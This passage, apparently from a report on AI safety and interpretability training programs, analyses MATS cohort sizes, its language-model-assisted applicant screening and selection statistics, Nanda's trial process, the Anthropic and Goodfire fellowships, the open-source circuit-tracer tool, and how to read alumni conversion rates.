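- Winter 2023–24: 63 × 0.44 ≈ 28 interpretability fellows
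- Summer 2024: 90 × 0.35 ≈ 32 interpretability fellows

The share would have fallen by a fifth while the number of fellows rose by about four. The second figure is based on a plan, as MATS hasn't published the final share. A participant in the same discussion counted 11 mechanistic interpretability mentors out of 39 for the summer, compared with about 8 out of 23 in the winter, which is also a smaller share but a larger number.

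MATS reports that it deliberately reduced the share of interpretability in its next cohort, winter 2025, and increased evaluations, oversight and control. It also set up an independent advisory board to help choose mentors. The cohort had about 80 fellows, slightly fewer than the previous one. If summer 2024 met its 35% target and the share then fell further, winter 2025 had fewer than 28 interpretability fellows, so their number fell as well as their share.

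Without percentages for the later cohorts, the most that can be worked out is how large a share each would have needed to match the 28 fellows of winter 2023–24:

- Summer 2025 needed about 29% of its 98 fellows.
- Summer 2026 needed between 23% and 26%, depending on whether it had 120 fellows or 108.

The summer 2026 cohort could therefore have had as many interpretability fellows as the winter 2023–24 cohort, even if the share working on interpretability was little more than half as large. Running three cohorts a year further reduces the share needed to match earlier yearly totals. The two cohorts that started in 2024 had about 60 interpretability fellows in total, if the summer cohort went as planned. Three cohorts of 100 would match that total if 20% of fellows worked on interpretability.

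### Counting streams in 2026

Another way to estimate the share is to classify streams by their descriptions. One possible rule is to count a stream as interpretability if its main aim is to explain networks through their internals or to test methods for doing so, and as mixed if it offers such work alongside other subjects.

Three of the seven streams that MATS described for summer 2026 qualify under this rule: Nanda's, Conmy's and ARC's. The megastream is mixed, because its projects range from model internals to control and security. The other three are about AI control, cybersecurity benchmarks and the theory of when trust in AI systems is justified.

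Of the eight streams described for autumn 2026, only ARC's counts as interpretability, while Anthropic's combines interpretability with other work. Three of the other six are in biosecurity, a track that MATS introduced that autumn along with one for people founding organisations. Both new tracks tend to lower interpretability's share of the program, even if they don't reduce the number of interpretability places.

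The figures of 43% and 13% can't be used as estimates of the share of fellows working on interpretability, because a program with 100 mentors has many more than seven or eight streams, and the ones described may not be typical. Streams also vary in size, and the mixed ones could contain many interpretability fellows or very few. The counts show that interpretability was still available in both rounds, but not whether its share rose or fell.

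Even a full list of streams wouldn't show how many fellows work on interpretability. Nanda now tells applicants that projects in his stream may involve studying a model's internals or using simpler methods, such as reading and editing its written reasoning. A fellow who uses only the simpler methods belongs to an interpretability stream but isn't doing interpretability in the usual sense. The 2026 share is therefore unknown, and so is whether the program now trains more interpretability researchers than it did in winter 2023–24. Recent cohorts are large enough that it could do so without interpretability making up a large share.

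### Tools and organisations begun by fellows

Timaeus is the clearest case of an interpretability organisation that grew out of MATS. It studies how a network's internal structure develops during training, an approach called developmental interpretability. Its executive director, Jesse Hoogland, was a fellow in the winter 2022–23 cohort and its extension. He became interested in the subject during that time and then helped organise two conferences, which led to the research agenda. Hoogland calls MATS the turning point that prepared him to become a technical AI safety researcher. He returned as a mentor in winter 2023–24, according to MATS.

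Hoogland's own stream was about deceptive AI, under Evan Hubinger, and not about interpretability. A count based on streams would have missed him.

The same is true of Nina Panickssery, who worked with Hubinger in summer 2023. MATS credits its program with her paper *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, which received an award at ACL 2024, a major conference on language processing. The paper makes a chosen behaviour more or less likely by using the same kind of steering as Nanda's exercise with happy and sad prompts. Panickssery later joined Anthropic as a research scientist and has mentored fellows at both MATS and SPAR.

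Her paper belonged to a line of work that had started at MATS a little earlier. When MATS asked mentors about the biggest result of their mentoring, one named the winter 2022–23 cohort's research on steering vectors and the internals of a maze-solving network. The mentor thought its impact had been huge, though mentors are unlikely to be neutral about their own fellows' work.

SAE Lens, a software library for training and studying sparse autoencoders, is less closely linked to the program. Its author, Joseph Bloom, was one of Nanda's fellows in winter 2023–24 and now leads the model transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute. MATS lists the library among his achievements but doesn't say that he wrote it during the fellowship. Bloom had also maintained TransformerLens, the library that ARENA uses in its exercises, so he probably had experience building interpretability tools beyond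 what he gained at MATS.

A fellow from the summer 2024 cohort co-founded Decode Research, an organisation that builds interpretability tools. MATS lists the organisation among that cohort's notable results but does not explain how the fellowship contributed.

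## How interpretability streams select their fellows

Most interpretability mentors at MATS choose from a shared pool of applicants that the program has screened, partly with a language model. Neel Nanda, also a MATS mentor, runs his own admissions, which begin with a research task and continue with a five-week trial.

### The shared process in summer 2026

*MATS fellow selection*, dated May 10, 2026, is the most detailed account of the shared process. It contains 31 statistical analyses covering the summer 2026 cohort and the four before it. Its unnamed author had access to MATS's application records, but MATS does not seem to have published it on its website. Its written summaries sometimes contradict its tables, which are more reliable.

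In most earlier rounds, each stream reviewed its own applicants. MATS centralised the process for summer 2026, when it had 2,210 applications, compared with 878 for winter 2025, according to *Cross-cohort validation & discovery*. The new process had three stages:

1. Applicants described their background and motivation and chose one or more tracks. A language model rejected those who clearly fell below a minimum standard.
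2. A language model graded the remaining applications against written rubrics. In the Empirical track, which includes most interpretability streams, these grades produced a single composite score.
3. The highest scorers, about 600 in the Empirical track, applied to particular streams. Each stream reviewed its own applicants and ranked the ones it wanted.

The numbers for each stage come from *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, which removes duplicate applications. Applicants could choose several tracks, so the Empirical column includes some who also chose others.

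| Stage | All tracks | Empirical track |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 1,683 |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 1,592 |
| Reached the streams | 804 | 638 |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 147 |
| Received an offer | 126 | 107 |

The first screen removed about a tenth of applicants, and the second stage removed 60% of the rest. Overall, 5.7% of applicants received an offer, within the 4 to 7% range that MATS gives in its advice to applicants.

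The language model also recommended whether each stream should consider each of its applicants. *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* reports that 8,340 of 9,143 pairings of an applicant with a stream received a favourable recommendation, and that the streams ranked 3% of those 8,340. The recommendations rarely ruled out anyone a stream wanted, but they did little to narrow the choice. Arthur Conmy's interpretability stream, for example, received a favourable recommendation for 329 of 333 applicants and ranked seven people.

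### Scoring one applicant

The composite score for the Empirical track combines five grades:

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Before adding up the scores, MATS multiplied the research grade by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the chosen streams, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area and by 0.60 if it was distant. Composite scores run from 0 to 4.

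A hypothetical applicant is a physicist with some programming experience who has done research in a neighbouring area. On the same scale, she scores 3 for research skills, 2 for machine-learning engineering, 3 for software engineering, 4 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills.

- Research skills: 3 × 0.85 = 2.55
- Technical execution: (0.50 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.20 × 4) = 2.70
- Composite: (0.50 × 2.55) + (0.35 × 2.70) + (0.15 × 3) = 2.67

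*Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports an average composite score of 2.46 among Empirical applicants who reached the streams, so she would have a reasonable chance of reaching them.

Her mathematics grade hardly affects this result, because it makes up only 7% of the composite (0.35 × 0.20). Lowering the grade from 4 to 2 would reduce her composite from 2.67 to 2.53, while directly relevant research experience would raise it to about 2.9.

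MATS chose the composite's weights by judgement. *Are the composite weights right?* compares them with equal weights for all five grades. It measures how often a randomly chosen applicant whom a stream ranked has a higher composite than a randomly chosen applicant whom no stream ranked. This happened about 67% of the time with both sets of weights, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The exact weights therefore made little difference to how well the composite predicted the streams' choices overall.

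The figures in *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* don't support the analysis's claim that streams almost never rank people in the bottom 30 or 40% of the Empirical applicants they review, which is its reason for recommending a hard cutoff. Streams ranked 19% of the lowest tenth, 30% of the third-lowest tenth and 2% of the fourth-lowest. A cutoff at 30% would have removed 32 of the 130 people whom streams ranked.

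Fourteen people missed the composite cutoff, but MATS advanced them to the streams because their coding-test scores were in the top tenth. Streams ranked five of them.

### What interpretability mentors looked for

*Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* groups the Empirical streams by subject. Eight of them, not counting Nanda's, did interpretability. They attracted 604 applicants, of whom 41 (6.8%) were ranked by at least one of the eight streams.

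| | Interpretability | Dangerous-capability evaluations | Control and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streams | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Applicants | 604 | 699 | 627 |
| Ranked | 41 (6.8%) | 60 (8.6%) | 59 (9.4%) |
| Effect of research skills | +0.81 | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| Effect of mathematics | +1.16 | −0.11 | +0.15 |
| Effect of machine-learning engineering | +0.23 | +0.31 | +0.23 |
| Effect of software engineering | +0.09 | +0.14 | +0.49 |
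| Effect of soft skills | +0.21 | −0.43 | +0.46 |

The effects come from a logistic regression, which estimates how much a one standard deviation increase in each grade changed an applicant's odds of a ranking if the other four grades stayed the same. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between an applicant's grade and the average. The effect of +1.16 for mathematics means that a grade one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds by about 3.2, which would raise a 7% chance of a ranking to about 19%. The same improvement in research skills would raise a 7% chance to about 14%.

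Interpretability streams therefore put the most value on an attribute that had almost no weight in the composite score. A strong mathematician with modest engineering skills could miss the cutoff and never be considered by the mentors most likely to want her. One suggestion in the analysis is to give streams a separate advisory score for their type of research, but this would help only if MATS calculated it before applying the cutoff.

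These effects are rough estimates. Only 325 of the 604 applicants had all five grades, and at most 41 of those could have been ranked. The analysis gives no margins of error for the individual effects. It also describes mathematics as strongly negative for control and oversight streams, but its table shows a small positive effect (+0.15). Those streams differ more clearly from interpretability streams in putting more weight on software engineering and soft skills.

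In the Empirical track as a whole, 107 of the 147 ranked applicants received an offer. At that rate, about 30 of the 41 people ranked by interpretability streams would have received one, and Nanda planned to take about eight fellows of his own. Summer 2026 therefore probably had at least as many interpretability fellows as winter 2023–24, which had about 28. This estimate could be too high because some of the 41 may have gone to streams in other fields, and one of the eight streams also works on control and oversight.

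### Judging research taste and AI-written answers

Many Empirical streams also used a research-taste test, in which applicants evaluated a hypothetical research direction. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that streams ranked 47% of the applicants who scored in the test's top category and 12% of those who scored in the bottom one. Test results were almost uncorrelated with the composite, so the test probably captured something the composite missed. These figures cover all Empirical subjects and measure mentors' preferences rather than the quality of applicants' later research.

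MATS marked 24 test-takers as having cheated with AI tools. Their average score was almost the same as the top category's, but streams ranked only three of them. A written test of judgement is hard to protect against cheating when a language model can do well on it.

MATS ran applicants' answers through a commercial detector of AI-written text, which flagged at least one answer from 37% of applicants, according to *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*. Applicants with a flagged answer were somewhat less likely to be ranked. It isn't clear whether reviewers penalised the style or the answers were worse. Such detectors also flag some people who used AI only for editing.

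### How poorly applications predict performance

Judging whether the streams chose well requires comparing applications with what fellows did later. The summer 2026 cohort had no performance ratings when the analysis was written, so the evidence comes from the winter 2025, summer 2025 and winter 2026 cohorts. It covers fellows in all fields, not just interpretability.

Mentors rated fellows on expertise in their field, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to MATS's mission. According to *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, mentors who thought well of a fellow tended to give high marks on all four, and this single overall impression accounted for 60 to 69% of the variation in the ratings.

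In *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, applicants' scores on a standard coding test predicted admission fairly well. A randomly chosen admitted applicant had outscored a randomly chosen rejected one 70 to 78% of the time, depending on the cohort. But the scores did not predict mentors' ratings, with correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

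Using all the application data together predicted mentors' ratings somewhat better. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines coding scores, education, experience and, for the two later cohorts, reviewers' assessments. Together they explained 8% of the variation in ratings in winter 2025, 34% in summer 2025 and 26% in winter 2026. These figures come from the table and contradict the written summary, which puts all three below 25%.

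Even these percentages are probably too high. Each formula was fitted to 55 to 67 fellows and judged on the same people, so it partly fitted chance differences between them. On average, five sets of random numbers would explain about 9% of the variation among 57 people. The 8% for winter 2025, which came from 57 fellows and about five measures, could therefore be due entirely to chance.

There is little evidence yet on whether language-model grading does better than human review. A simplified version of the 2026 grading explained about 5% of the variation in earlier applicants' ratings, compared with about 17% for human reviewers. The comparison used only part of the 2026 scoring system, so it doesn't settle the question.

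The ratings are an imperfect target too. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares them with the grades that fellows received for their research plans during the program. The correlation was 0.23 in winter 2025 and fell to 0.06 a year later. Because the two assessments barely agree, an application form is unlikely to predict both. The plan grades also had almost no relationship with later publications.

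Changes to the selection process have had no obvious effect on mentors' ratings of fellows. The average rating was between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in all four cohorts from summer 2024 to winter 2026, according to *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*. The program grew over that period, so keeping the average steady may be an achievement. But mentors may judge fellows against others in the same cohort, in which case the average would stay steady even if quality changed.

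### What range restriction does to these results

Only admitted applicants receive performance ratings, which makes useful tests look less predictive than they are. Most people with very low coding scores never become fellows, so fellows' scores cover a narrower range than applicants' scores. This narrowing, called range restriction, weakens the correlation between test scores and ratings.

If *r* is the correlation among all applicants and *u* is the spread of fellows' scores as a fraction of all applicants' scores, a standard formula gives the correlation among fellows:

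*r*′ = *ur* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*²)

Suppose the correlation among all applicants is 0.5, which would make the test very useful, and the fellows' scores are 40% as spread out as all applicants' scores. The correlation among fellows is then only about 0.22. With about 70 fellows, as in the two larger samples, chance alone can move a correlation by more than 0.2 in either direction, so a good test could easily appear to have no value.

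Selection can even make the correlation between coding scores and later ratings negative among admitted fellows. Someone admitted with a weak coding score usually had another strength, such as a good research record. If that strength matters more than coding during the fellowship, the weaker coders will receive better ratings than the stronger ones.

The same problem affects the one comparison with an outside test. The megastream, which Anthropic and OpenAI researchers ran, gave selected applicants a five-hour research-engineering task. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of 0.05 between the composite and the task score among the 87 people who completed the task, with a margin of error from −0.17 to +0.26. All 87 had already passed several selection steps.

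*Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* finds that among everyone who applied to the Empirical track, applicants whom a stream ranked had higher composite scores than the others 82% of the time. Among only those who reached the streams, the figure was 68%. The first figure overstates how well the composite predicts rankings, because most applicants with low composites were cut before a stream could rank them. The second understates it because of range restriction, since the cut left a narrower range of scores to compare.

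The analysis recommends dropping the coding test or giving it less weight. The evidence supports this for choosing among applicants who have already passed a screen, but it doesn't show that coding ability is irrelevant or that the test can't identify people who would struggle. MATS kept a three-to-five-hour coding assessment for the winter 2027 cohort, alongside a research-taste assessment. Empirical applicants take a 20-minute reasoning test, then one or both of these assessments, before they choose streams.

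### Nanda's research task and five-week trial

Nanda asks applicants to do a small piece of research. For the winter 2026 round, they spent about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice. They then sent him a write-up and a summary, for which he allowed up to two more hours. In a good submission, the applicant proposes a hypothesis about a model, tests it and explains the evidence for and against it. Ideally, Nanda also learns something new from the application.

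He also encourages applicants to use language models for code and writing, because researchers use them in their work. This avoids some of the problems MATS had with its research-taste test, though he still rejects careless AI-written reports.

The best 32 or so applicants enter a paid, five-week online exploration phase. For the first three weeks, they work part-time, reading papers, learning techniques and trying projects that take a few days. They then work full-time in pairs on a two-week research sprint. Nanda chooses about eight of them for the 12-week research phase, mainly based on their sprints.

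In an earlier version, in winter 2023–24, Nanda's fellows did a month-long remote course ending in a sprint, which MATS says helped decide who would continue. Nanda took ten fellows that winter and eight in summer 2025. For each of the winter and summer 2026 cohorts, he planned for about 32 people in the exploration phase and about eight in the research phase.

Applications for the summer 2026 round of Neel Nanda's MATS stream closed on December 23, 2025, more than five months before the research phase began on June 1. The exploration phase ran from February 2 to March 6 (Ha, 2025, *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*). Nanda's stream is also listed for winter 2027. His MATS page says he has worked with about 60 fellows, but gives no figures for the latest round. His announcements don't give the number of people who submit a research task, so his acceptance rate can't be compared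 with the 6.8% ranked by the other interpretability streams.

### What the trial gains and what it costs

The trial gives Nanda evidence of skills that application forms barely reveal. In two weeks, he can see whether people notice flaws in their results, abandon an idea that isn't working and explain what they found. The trial also helps people with little relevant experience. Five of his eight fellows in summer 2025 had done almost no mechanistic interpretability before.

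Twenty-three of Nanda's trainees also went through MATS's ordinary process in summer 2026, and their results suggest that he and the composite select for different things. In this small group, streams ranked trainees at about the same rate whether they had failed the composite (eight of 14, or 57%) or passed it (five of nine, or 56%). The rankings may include Nanda's own, so they don't prove that other mentors independently agreed with him.

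Nobody has published a comparison of how well sprints and applications predict later research. Nanda describes his selection as very noisy. Working in pairs adds noise because a participant's result depends partly on their partner.

About 24 of the 32 people in each exploration phase don't reach Nanda's research phase. They spend two full-time weeks and three part-time weeks on the exploration phase, but they are paid and learn something. The median participant thought the time was worth 1.5 to 2.5 times what they would otherwise have done. In summer 2025, five people whom Nanda did not take found other MATS mentors through the phase, and he helped eight to ten others turn their sprints into papers. Conmy, another interpretability mentor, also plans to interview people from the sprint whom Nanda doesn't take, so both mentors can use the evidence from one trial.

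Some people find the competition very stressful. Two full-time weeks are hard to combine with a job, and most events take place in the evening UK time, which is the middle of the night in much of Asia. The process is meant to look beyond credentials, but it may still favour people with free time in convenient time zones.

The initial task is harder to justify because it is unpaid and every applicant has to do it. A hundred unsuccessful applicants spend at least 1,200 hours on it in total. Nanda designed the task to be useful practice whatever the outcome. Some unsuccessful applicants have told him they enjoyed it, but those who felt it had wasted their time were probably less likely to tell him.

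The ordinary route can take just as long for someone who gets far. yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, recorded spending 22 hours on a MATS application that didn't lead to an offer: four on the general form, 13 on applications to individual streams, two on the coding test and three on a mentor's work test. But MATS now asks for only a few hours of work at first, and only applicants who advance take the longer tests. Most rejected applicants therefore spend much less time than Nanda's applicants do.

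Either process would waste less effort if applicants got better feedback. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* argues for rejection letters tailored to applicants' needs, so that promising people know what to do next. A mentor can comment on much more in a research write-up than in a form, but commenting on every write-up would take a lot of Nanda's time.

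## Fellowships run by Anthropic, Goodfire and other companies

In a company fellowship, one employer chooses the research problems, supplies the mentors, watches the fellows work for months and can then hire some of them. MATS fellows, by contrast, can apply to mentors from many organisations, none of which runs the program. Anthropic's fellowship covers several fields, while Goodfire, an interpretability company in San Francisco, runs one only for interpretability. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind recruits his fellows through MATS instead.

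### How Anthropic's program grew

When Anthropic announced its program in December 2024, it planned a pilot for 10 to 15 people. Its researchers had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year, and the company thought many other capable people wanted to move into AI safety but didn't know how. The pilot was intended mainly for mid-career technical professionals. Fellows would start in March 2025, work full-time for six months and each produce a paper as first or joint first author.

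By autumn 2026, Anthropic had taken more than 200 fellows. Fellowships now last four months, with several cohorts a year. The program has also expanded beyond safety, and the January 2027 cohort has five tracks, including machine-learning systems and reinforcement learning, according to a listing by the University of Southern California's engineering school, USC Viterbi. Interpretability is one of several subjects in the safety track, and Anthropic doesn't say how many fellows choose it. Although the program has grown more than tenfold, the number of interpretability places may have grown much less.

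### Projects, pay and public models

Applicants provide references, take technical tests and have interviews that include a discussion of research. Anthropic uses the program partly to recruit, and looks for applicants who would be interested in a permanent job there.

Anthropic's researchers then pitch projects to the new fellows, who choose one and shape it with the mentor. The megastream at MATS works much the same way, but its pitches come from several employers.

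Sparse autoencoders list the active features for every token separately, so even a short conversation can produce thousands of results, many of them about grammar or wording. This was a practical problem for Anthropic's interpretability team, so in a project in the company's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson averaged the activations over a whole turn of the conversation and trained an autoencoder on the averages.

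In one example, a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9. The ordinary autoencoder's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the new one's strongest feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model acting as judge rated the new features as the more complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But they were less useful for picking out a particular turn from a set of ten, with 74% accuracy compared with 95% for the ordinary features.

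Anthropic pays fellows $3,850 a week, or roughly $16,700 a month, and provides about $15,000 a month for computing. The computing budget is close to what MATS now allows technical fellows. The stipend is more than two and a half times what MATS pays, although MATS also covers housing and meals. Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows, who must already have the right to work in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada.

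Fellows mostly use public models instead of Anthropic's internal systems. Interpretability fellows need open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because a public interface to a model like Claude returns text but not activations. The turn-averaging project used a seven-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Other researchers can repeat experiments on these models, and fellows can continue them after leaving. But fellows get less practice with the larger models that Anthropic's own team studies. Anthropic promises access to frontier models in its Residency, which it opened in autumn 2026 for professors, founders and senior engineers from other technical fields.

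### What the publication and hiring figures mean

The earliest outcome figures come from Anthropic's December 2025 post on X, as reported by Blockchain News. Anthropic later used similar figures, worded differently, in its job posting for the cohorts starting in May and July 2026. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) gives a wider range for job offers. All of these figures cover every research area in the program.

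| Date | Source | Papers | Jobs at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Blockchain News | 80% of the first cohort published papers | 40% of the first cohort joined |
| For applications due January 2026 | Anthropic | over 80% in previous cohorts produced papers | over 40% in previous cohorts received an offer |
| June 2026 | Rumage | over 80% of the first cohort produced papers | 25 to 50% in previous cohorts received an offer |
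| Autumn 2026 | Anthropic | over 65% of fellows published work | over 35% in past cohorts joined |

The 80% figure probably describes only the first cohort. A 2026 notice from the University of Chicago attributes it to "one of our earlier cohorts", which is closer to the wording of the post on X than to that of the job posting. The hiring figures are harder to reconcile. Some people turn down offers, so the share who receive one should be at least as large as the share who join.

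If the first cohort had the planned 10 to 15 members, 40% was four to six people, and one person's decision would have changed that figure by more than the five-point fall to 35%. The fall in publication, from 80% to 65%, corresponds to about two people.

Later cohorts have also had less time to publish. Fellows who started a four-month term in July 2026 were still in the program when Anthropic was taking applications for January, and a paper can take months to finish after a fellowship ends. Suppose 80% of 120 earlier fellows have published, but only 45% of 80 recent fellows have. The overall rate would be 66%, and it would rise to 80% if the recent fellows eventually published as often as the earlier ones.

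Hiring also takes time, especially for fellows who first return to a degree. Anthropic's latest hiring figure excludes current fellows but includes those who finished recently. A larger program could also have a lower hiring rate simply because vacancies grew more slowly than the number of fellows.

The number of people hired has almost certainly risen. If 150 fellows had finished by autumn 2026, a 35% hiring rate would mean more than 50 hires, compared with four to six from the pilot. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many of them do interpretability, because a fellow who studied cyberattacks and joined a security team would count the same as one who joined the interpretability team.

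### The open-source circuits project

Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two fellows in the first cohort, built a public tool for studying the internal steps that lead to a model's answer. Their mentors, Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, had helped develop Anthropic's method for making attribution graphs, the maps of connected features that ARENA's participants now learn to build. The method had no public code when the fellows began.

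In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe how their software library makes a graph. Besides attention heads, a transformer has MLP layers, which process the information at each position separately. For each MLP layer, the library needs a transcoder, a second network that predicts the layer's output from its input. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder uses only a few features at a time.

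The library runs the model on the prompt, records the active features and then holds the attention patterns and some scaling factors fixed. Under those conditions, the input to any feature *t* is a sum:

input to *t* = constant + *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + …

Here the *z*s are the activations of earlier features, and the *w*s are the strengths of their connections to *t*. Each product, such as *w*₁*z*₁, is one earlier feature's direct effect on *t* and becomes an arrow in the graph. The full sum also includes contributions from the prompt's tokens and the transcoders' errors. The library calculates all the arrows into a feature in one backward pass through the model, then prunes the weak ones.

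To test the library, the fellows asked Gemma 2, a small open-weight model from Google, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained features for Texas between those for Dallas and Austin, which suggested that the model first identified the state. The fellows then suppressed the Texas features and strongly activated features for California. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. This result is much better evidence than the graph alone, because it shows that changing the intermediate step changes the answer.

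The graphs don't show why attention heads attended to particular words, because the method holds attention fixed. If the transcoders reproduce the model poorly, much of the influence passes through error terms that nobody can interpret. Each graph also covers only one prompt, and researchers have to label and group many of the features by hand.

### What outsiders could do with it

Anthropic released the tool on May 29, 2025, less than three months after Hanna arrived in Berkeley. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), researchers could generate graphs for several open-weight models, annotate and share the graphs, and change features to test their explanations. Decode Research, which a MATS fellow co-founded, added the tool to its website Neuronpedia so people could make graphs without writing code.

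The fellows also trained and shared many of the transcoders. This mattered because training them takes a lot of computing power, and a graph needs one for every MLP layer. The library handled models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with two billion in earlier open-source work. Smaller models ran on Google's free computing service.

Lin (2025) reported in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that users had generated almost 5,000 graphs within two weeks of the release. This shows interest, but many of the graphs were probably quick trials. By August, use had become more substantial. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) described joint work by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, Decode Research and the nonprofit EleutherAI. Four teams divided the work of building and comparing 11 types of transcoder. In 2026, Neuronpedia listed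 a community project that looks for recurring patterns in attribution graphs.

Hanna also used the tool for a second fellowship paper with Ameisen, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). Anthropic had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyming word in advance and wrote the rest of the line to lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether open-weight Qwen models planned ahead in this way.

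One of their tests used sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model has to take into account a word it hasn't written yet. The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest one studied in detail, with 14 billion parameters, got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Its graphs contained features for "accountant" that led to the choice of "an". Switching off such features made the models worse at these cases, and amplifying them corrected many of the models' mistakes.

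The models planned much less when they wrote rhyming couplets. The larger ones rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme early, but they seldom wrote the rest of the line to fit a chosen word. Besides producing a public version of Anthropic's method, the fellowship showed that one of the company's best-known findings didn't fully hold in another family of models.

### Where the two fellows went

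Hanna returned to his doctorate at the University of Amsterdam, where he still works on interpretability, and received a Google PhD Fellowship in October 2025. In 2026 he was still updating the library. Anthropic's figures would include him among the fellows who published but not among those who joined the company, so the hiring rate understates how many fellows continue in research.

It is less clear what Piotrowski did next. The November 2025 paper on the library lists his affiliation as Anthropic and Hanna's as Amsterdam. Anthropic may have hired him, but the affiliation may only show where he did the work.

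Hanna and Piotrowski had both worked on interpretability before. Hanna had taken part in Redwood's REMIX program in January 2023 and later published a study of how GPT-2 compares numbers. Piotrowski had co-written research on geometric structures inside transformers, first presented at a workshop in 2024, according to ML Anthology's *Piotrowski, Mateusz*. Their experience may help explain how they released a working tool so quickly. It also makes the project weak evidence that a company fellowship can turn a beginner into an interpretability researcher.

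### Goodfire's fellowship

For autumn 2025, Goodfire planned to take "several" research fellows and research engineering fellows for three months of full-time work in its San Francisco office. Each would work with a senior researcher on one of the company's existing lines of research, which included interpreting scientific models, such as the genomics model Evo 2, and finding out whether a language model has memorised its training data. Goodfire expected the work to result in a paper, a product or a piece of infrastructure, so a fellow could succeed without publishing anything.

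Goodfire didn't require experience in interpretability, but applicants needed a strong machine-learning background and the ability to carry out a project on their own. It was particularly interested in engineers who wanted to change fields, so someone who had built distributed computing systems could be a good candidate. Fellows needed permission to work in the United States. Goodfire paid them a salary based on experience and covered their computing costs.

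Goodfire has also offered smaller fellowships. One version of *Research Fellow, AI Interpretability*, a listing for early-career applicants, describes a one- to two-month project. Another version, from mid-2025, describes a fellowship of about 20 hours a week that ends with a co-authored blog post. The later program was longer and more like a temporary job.

Goodfire described the shorter version as a pathway to a full-time role for people who did well, but warned in a posting for the fixed-term fellowship that permanent jobs were not guaranteed. It does not seem to have announced a similar round for 2026, or to have published how many fellows it took or hired, which would be needed to calculate a conversion rate. Anyone hired from this program would probably work on interpretability, which isn't true at Anthropic.

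### Do company programs enlarge the field?

Anthropic argued in 2024 that new funding and mentoring would expand the pool of safety researchers. Its fellowship doesn't require a doctorate, publications or previous machine-learning experience, and successful fellows have come from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. Most fellows don't join Anthropic afterwards. The company says it has helped many of them find full-time safety work elsewhere, but doesn't say how many. Some of its staff, including Dan Mossing, an interpretability researcher who mentors at MATS, also train people who may never work at Anthropic.

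The programs may also draw existing talent towards their sponsors. Anthropic's stipend is high enough to attract people who would otherwise have gone to MATS or stayed at a university. The company also prefers applicants who want to work there, and they might have applied for a job anyway. Fellows spend four months learning the company's methods from people who can recommend them for a job. Rumage describes fierce competition between AI companies for technical staff, and a fellowship lets a company identify promising people before its rivals do.

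The 35% hiring rate doesn't show which of these views is right, because it counts new and experienced researchers equally. A physicist who learns interpretability as a fellow and then joins Anthropic makes the field larger. An experienced interpretability researcher who leaves a university for the same job mostly moves within the field, although the university may train a replacement.

The public benefit of these fellowships is easier to see in the tools they produce than in the number of researchers they add. Hanna and Piotrowski's library gave people at other organisations a method they would otherwise have had to build themselves, and it remained useful whatever either fellow did next. But it also spread Anthropic's approach to interpretability, which could lead outside researchers to concentrate on the company's preferred methods. To measure the effect on the number of researchers, we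 would need to know what interpretability fellows did before the program and where they worked a year later. Anthropic and Goodfire could both publish that without naming anyone.

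## How many participants become full-time interpretability researchers

None of the main programs publishes the share of its participants who become full-time interpretability researchers. Their published figures usually cover all of AI safety, and for MATS alone they range from 49% to 80%. Most of that spread comes from differences in what counts as success and which alumni each figure includes.

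### Four outcomes behind one percentage

A conversion rate is the share of a program's participants who later hold a stated kind of job. Published rates often merge four outcomes:

- Any AI safety work, which includes jobs but also independent research on a grant, a doctorate on a related subject or another fellowship.
- Paid AI safety employment, in any branch of the field from policy to security.
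- Paid interpretability employment, where the main task is to explain models through their internals.
- Additional employment, meaning a job in the field that the person would not have had without the program.

A fellow who studies attention heads at MATS and then takes a job testing models for dangerous abilities at a government institute is working in AI safety but not in interpretability. Wes Gurnee now works on Anthropic's interpretability team, though perhaps not because of MATS.

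These figures also depend on when they were measured. ARENA's job figures describe the last day of the course, while Anthropic's hiring rate of over 35% covers several cohorts that finished at different times. Neither separates interpretability from other work.

### The 2024 alumni survey

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, the last of which took place in summer 2023. Of about 157 alumni, 72 (46%) replied. Among respondents, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS adds these together to get 78%.

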